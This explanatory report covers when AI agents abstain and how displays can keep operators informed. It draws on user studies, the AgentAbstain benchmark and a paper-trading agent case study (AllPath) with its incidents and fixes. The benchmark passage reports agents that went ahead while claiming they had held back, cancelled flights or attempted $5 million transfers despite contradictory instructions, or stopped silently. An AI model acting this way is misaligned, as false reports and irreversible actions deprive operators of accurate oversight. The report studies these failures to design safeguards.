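Abstention can nevertheless keep confident users listening. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. The other group received advice every time. The researchers then measured how often people followed the AI's advice on the last two decisions:

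| Followed the advice | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The small fall among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between them and the self-rated experts was statistically significant. Among the experts, abstention mainly prevented a decline in following advice. Those who received constant advice followed it less and less, although all of it was sound. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained also reported less mental effort.

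Because the AI abstained at random, the study shows how people respond to a selective adviser, not whether the AI abstained at the right moments. Following more advice helps only if the advice is good, and although all of it was good in this experiment, an operator can't count on that.

Some users do not accept an abstention as final. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an AI assistant for policy research that explains why it cannot answer. One participant systematically rephrased questions until the assistant produced a result, while others disliked the abstentions. Rephrasing makes sense if the original question was unclear, but if the evidence is missing, it may only produce a guess. A control-room system could show earlier abstentions next to the eventual answer, so that a colleague can see, for example, that the AI answered only on the fifth attempt.

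### How often AI agents abstain when they should

All of this assumes that the AI abstains when it should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 AI models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other was identical except for a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a broken tool, contradictory instructions or a missing detail. An agent that always acted or always refused would therefore fail one task in every pair.

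On average, the models completed 80.6 per cent of the sound tasks but abstained on only 59.1 per cent of the tasks where they should have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same, at 59.4 per cent, and was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0 per cent) than at acting (76.5 per cent). The tests used models available by May 2026, so newer ones may do better. But models that were better at completing tasks were not necessarily better at abstaining, and in some model families abstention got worse from one generation to the next.

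The models handled both halves of the pair correctly in about 56 per cent of cases involving a failed tool, but in only 28 per cent of those involving conflicting evidence. When a problem emerged during a task and the agent failed to abstain, a tool had already returned the warning sign to the agent in 74 per cent of cases.

Looking at what the agents did and what they told the user gives four outcomes for the tasks that called for abstention:

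| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and told the user | 59.9% |
| The agent held back but did not tell the user | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| The agent went ahead and then told the user that it had held back | 2.6% |

An agent that stops without telling anyone leaves the operator to guess why nothing has happened. In rare cases, an agent gives the operator a false assurance about an action, which is worse because the action may be impossible to undo. Several agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three agents tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

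The screen should therefore show events as the executor recorded them. If the agent reports that it did not send the money but the executor's log contains a transfer, the operator needs to see the transfer. If the agent stops without giving a result, the surrounding software should display "stopped without a result" and the time of the last completed step.

The surrounding software can also decide what happens to a suspicious tool result before the model sees it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes SilentGuard, a program that checks every result for evidence that it must be wrong and repeats the check once if a result fails. When the researchers only warned the models that a result had failed, the share of wrong outcomes ranged from 0 to 59 per cent depending on the model. The choice of model mattered far less when the software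 decided what to do with the result. In the B7 system, a flow reading that contradicts the readings at both ends of the line would never reach the model as a valid number, and the operator would see "line 13 not assessed, readings conflict".

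## A deployed trading agent whose screens misled its operator

Several of these faults occurred together in AllPath, the trading agent whose screen showed an order's submission time as the time of the trade. The paper *AllPath*, by Tian Zhang and Meng Li, describes about seven and a half weeks of the agent's use, from August to early October 2026. Zhang operated the agent, which traded US shares and options in a paper-trading account, using real prices but simulated money.

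### From rule to broker

Each AllPath strategy is a file of rules, such as "buy $2,000 of AMD shares if the price falls below $155". A share order takes the following path:

1. A rules engine compares market prices with the rules and proposes an order when a rule's condition holds. The agent can also propose an order during a chat with the operator.
2. Code checks the order against fixed limits on risk.
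3. If the strategy requires confirmation, the order waits until the operator approves it on a web page or through a link that works only once.
4. The software marks the order as taken, so that it cannot run twice, and sends it to the broker.
5. The software records the broker's reply in a journal.

Some orders skip the third step, the operator's approval. A strategy can let certain rules, including stop-losses, place orders without it, and option orders never require it.

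The agent can also propose changes to the strategies, either in a chat or after its nightly review of the day's trading. Code then checks that the revised file is readable, that it belongs to an existing strategy and that its version number has gone up. A revision is not allowed to change whether a strategy is active or how much it may do without approval. Until 27 August, the operator decided on every revision. From that evening, nightly revisions took effect automatically if they passed the code checks, while revisions from chats still needed the operator's approval.

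### Four strategies that the software was not watching

The first incident involved stop-losses. *Understanding Order Types* (2026), a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, defines a stop-loss as an order to buy or sell a share once its price reaches a set level. Investors use it to limit losses. In AllPath, the rules engine does this by monitoring the price and sending a sell order when it falls too far. For example, one strategy sells its shares in the chipmaker Micron if the price falls below $900. If the engine is not monitoring that strategy, the shares don't have this protection.

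All four strategies then in use had the status "draft", and the engine ignored drafts. Their stop-losses were off for days while every page displayed the strategies as usual. No check failed, because the code checks examine orders and revisions, and an unmonitored strategy produces no orders. The operator found the problem by hand.

AllPath's pages now put a "not monitored" badge on any strategy in this state and show the time of the last check. The badge is a mode indicator, and unlike "draft" it makes clear that the shares aren't being monitored. The last-check time helps the operator notice a different failure, in which the strategy is active but the engine has stopped. If the page shows one time for the whole engine, that time will look recent even while the engine is skipping a particular strategy, so the operator needs the badge as well.

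*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an eight-week study of a personal-assistant agent, describes a similar omission. A new daily analysis passed its tests and reached the production computer, but it never ran because nobody remembered to add it to the schedule. Wu's remedy was software that compares the jobs that should run with those that are scheduled. AllPath could likewise alert the operator whenever the account holds shares without an active stop-loss, so that the operator would not have to be looking at the right page to notice. Such a tool should report discrepancies without correcting them. At first, Wu's software also updated the schedule, and a bug in it created duplicate entries three times before Wu limited it to reporting.

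### A submission time shown as a trade time

In the second incident, an order went to the broker at 16:27 on a Monday. The screen showed this as the time of the fill, which is when the broker carries out the trade. The order did not fill until 09:34 on Tuesday, so the operator misread the state of the account for 17 hours.

The gap fits US market hours, since regular trading ends at 16:00 in New York and resumes at 09:30. Alpaca's *Placing Orders*, a guide from a US broker for people who trade through software, explains that an ordinary order submitted after 16:00 waits until the next trading day. Until then its status may be "accepted", which means the broker has received the order but not yet sent it to a trading venue. The status becomes "filled" only when the trade is complete. A customer can still cancel an accepted order, but an operator who thinks the trade is complete has no reason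 to try, even if bad news comes out overnight.

Checking the age of the information would not have caught this fault, because the displayed time was a correct source timestamp that belonged to a different event. The broker had also accepted the order normally, so the code had no error to detect, and the operator discovered the mistake.

AllPath now labels and timestamps an order's submission and fill separately. If an order's outcome is unknown, the screen shows "status unconfirmed". The paper's catalogue of faults also mentions a fix for these labels that a reviewer found incomplete. This is an easy mistake in a system with several pages and a journal, because correcting the label in one place leaves the old wording in the others.

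A trading agent's report of its trades can also be wrong, even when the underlying records are accurate. In *FIDES-Live*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) audited ten AI services over 7,299 rounds of simulated cryptocurrency trading. After each round, the model received the results and had to report its cash, total account value, holdings and number of filled orders. Of the reports the researchers could score, 90.81 per cent were entirely correct. One service produced valid trading decisions 98.73 per cent of the time but correct reports only 14.33 per cent of the time.

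A report also failed if it had the wrong format, so these figures are not rates of false statements. Every change in cash and holdings agreed with the recorded fills, which is another reason for a screen to take its figures from such records.

### Five rules used up by trades that never happened

The third incident happened after nightly revisions had become automatic. AllPath sent option orders while the market was closed. The broker's system replied with HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful web request, but the reply contained no order number. AllPath's code relied on the status code and recorded the failed orders in the journal as "submitted", although no trades existed.

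The mistake also switched off five one-time rules. One-time rules in AllPath act once and then stop, so that a sell rule does not send another order every time the engine checks the price. The software counted these five as used, so they would have done nothing if their conditions had been met again, much like the strategies in draft. None of the automatic checks detected this. The operator noticed it while reading the journal.

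If a reply has no order number, the code now reports a failure and does not record the order as submitted. Zhang and Li also conclude that the software should confirm the necessary conditions before a scheduled action, which here would mean checking that the market is open.

A missing order number does not always mean that the broker has no order. The broker might accept an order but send back a damaged reply, and a program that then tried again could buy twice. Alpaca lets customers attach their own identifier to each order and use it to look the order up later, so software can check whether the order exists before restoring the one-time rule or trying again.

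### What the approval cards recalculate

AllPath's approval cards deal with changes that happen before the operator responds, a problem in any system where people take time to decide. In the six cases where the operator reviewed a nightly revision before it took effect, the decision took between 11 minutes and 80.7 hours, with a median of 8.8 hours. Both the share price and the strategy file can change in that time.

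The order card therefore updates its figures each time the operator opens it. A demonstration card shows how this helps:

| Field | Value on the card |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Buy $2,000 of AMD |
| Rule | Buy when the price is below $155 |
| Price when the rule fired | $154.62 |
| Price now | $164.15 |
| Change since then | +6.2% |
| Estimated purchase | About 12.18 shares |

The card shows the operator that the price is no longer below $155, so the reason for the purchase is gone. A card that showed only the rule and the original price would still make the order look justified. This card also shows whether the market is open, which tells the operator whether the order would fill now or at the next opening.

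Showing the current price does not stop a trade that no longer fits its rule. In its notes on past trades, the agent recorded approval delays of roughly 20 to 120 minutes. In one case, a rule to sell Micron above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038. In another, a rule to buy below $1,030 led to a purchase at $1,034. The agent concluded that it should treat each trigger as a zone of about 1 per cent on either side. This is reasonable if the operator doesn't mind small differences, but if the price limit matters, the executor should check the rule again just before sending the order.

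For a revised strategy, the card shows the differences between the proposed file and the current one. The software, not the agent, computes these differences each time the page loads, and the agent supplies a written reason. In another demonstration, the card shows a stop-loss on Nvidia shares moving from $140 to $150 and shows that the strategy's status and need for confirmation are unchanged.

### The stale proposal caught before release

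An independent reviewer who tried to break the software during development found that two proposals could start from the same version of a strategy, and approving the older one could undo a change the operator had already accepted. This is why it matters to show how a proposal differs from the current strategy.

Suppose a strategy has a stop-loss at $140. Proposal A raises it to $150. Proposal B, based on the same original file, changes only a buying rule, so its copy still has the stop-loss at $140. The operator approves A and later B. If the software then replaces the whole file with B's version, the stop-loss drops back to $140. A list of differences calculated when the agent wrote B would include only the buying rule, so the operator could not see the reversal.

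The digest check would not have prevented this, because the change was in the file that proposal B would replace, not in the proposal itself. AllPath therefore saves a copy of the original file with every proposal. Before applying the revision, it compares that copy with the current file byte by byte and refuses the revision if they differ at all. In the example, approving A changes the file, so AllPath would refuse B.

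AllPath received 119 proposed revisions in 53 days, just over two a day, so rejecting one over a stray space would have been acceptable. The comparison did not block any of them.

When a newer proposal from the chat replaces an earlier draft, the software also marks the earlier draft as superseded and cancels its approval link, as it did for three drafts on 8 September. Otherwise, an operator who opened an old message could approve a draft that the agent had already replaced.

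### What the operator and the code each caught

The 119 revisions fall into three groups:

| Source and procedure | Proposed | Applied | Rejected by the operator | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, operator approves | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly review, automatic | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, operator approves | 57 | 53 | 1 | 3 |

The operator rejected the two nightly proposals because of a disagreement about the market that changing the code could not resolve. Both proposals would have bought shares close to the current price after a rise, while the operator expected prices to fall back.

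The operator stayed involved even with automatic approval. The agent added 19 rules through its automatic revisions, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. The removals do not show that the rules were bad, because the operator may have had other reasons for restructuring a strategy. Zhang and Li see the removals as a sign that the operator still reviewed the agent's changes, but afterwards and through the chat.

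The paper's catalogue contains 20 incidents and defects. Reviewers caught 13 before release, six surfaced in production, and one entry records a design decision. The operator found three of the six production problems: the strategies in draft, the missing order numbers and an email password corrupted by an invisible space. Code limited the effects of the other three, which were an invalid price from a data feed, an unreadable analysis from the agent and a missing program that delayed closing option positions by two and a half hours.

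The count of six excludes the submission-time fault. The full catalogue lists it as found by the reviewers, but the paper's shorter table lists it as found by the operator in production. Including it would make seven production incidents, four of them found by the operator.

Wu reports a similar pattern, in which people reading the agent's output as ordinary users discovered about 70 per cent of the study's 22 failures, while 4,286 automated tests and hundreds of other checks mostly kept passing. The figure exaggerates the weakness of testing because the collection excludes faults that tests caught early. It also comes from one system, and Wu, who ran it, may have been unusually attentive.

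### One operator and no real money

AllPath has the same limitation. Zhang was the operator, helped select the incidents, and explained the rejected proposals partly from memory. Timestamps and file histories support the counts, but another operator might have overlooked the journal entries or spotted the draft strategies on the first day.

The lack of real money may also have affected the decisions. Zhang and Li note that financial stress could make an operator more vigilant, or so anxious that they override the agent too often. Simulated trades also leave out some costs. Alpaca's simulation, for example, does not account for price changes caused by delays or for the effect of an order on the market, according to its *Paper Trading* guide. AllPath's paper does not name its broker, so the details of its simulation may differ.

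Nobody has tested whether the new displays help anyone other than Zhang. Zhang already knew that a strategy could sit in draft without protection, and so knew what the "not monitored" badge was for. A fairer test would put one strategy into draft without telling a new operator and measure how long they take to notice.
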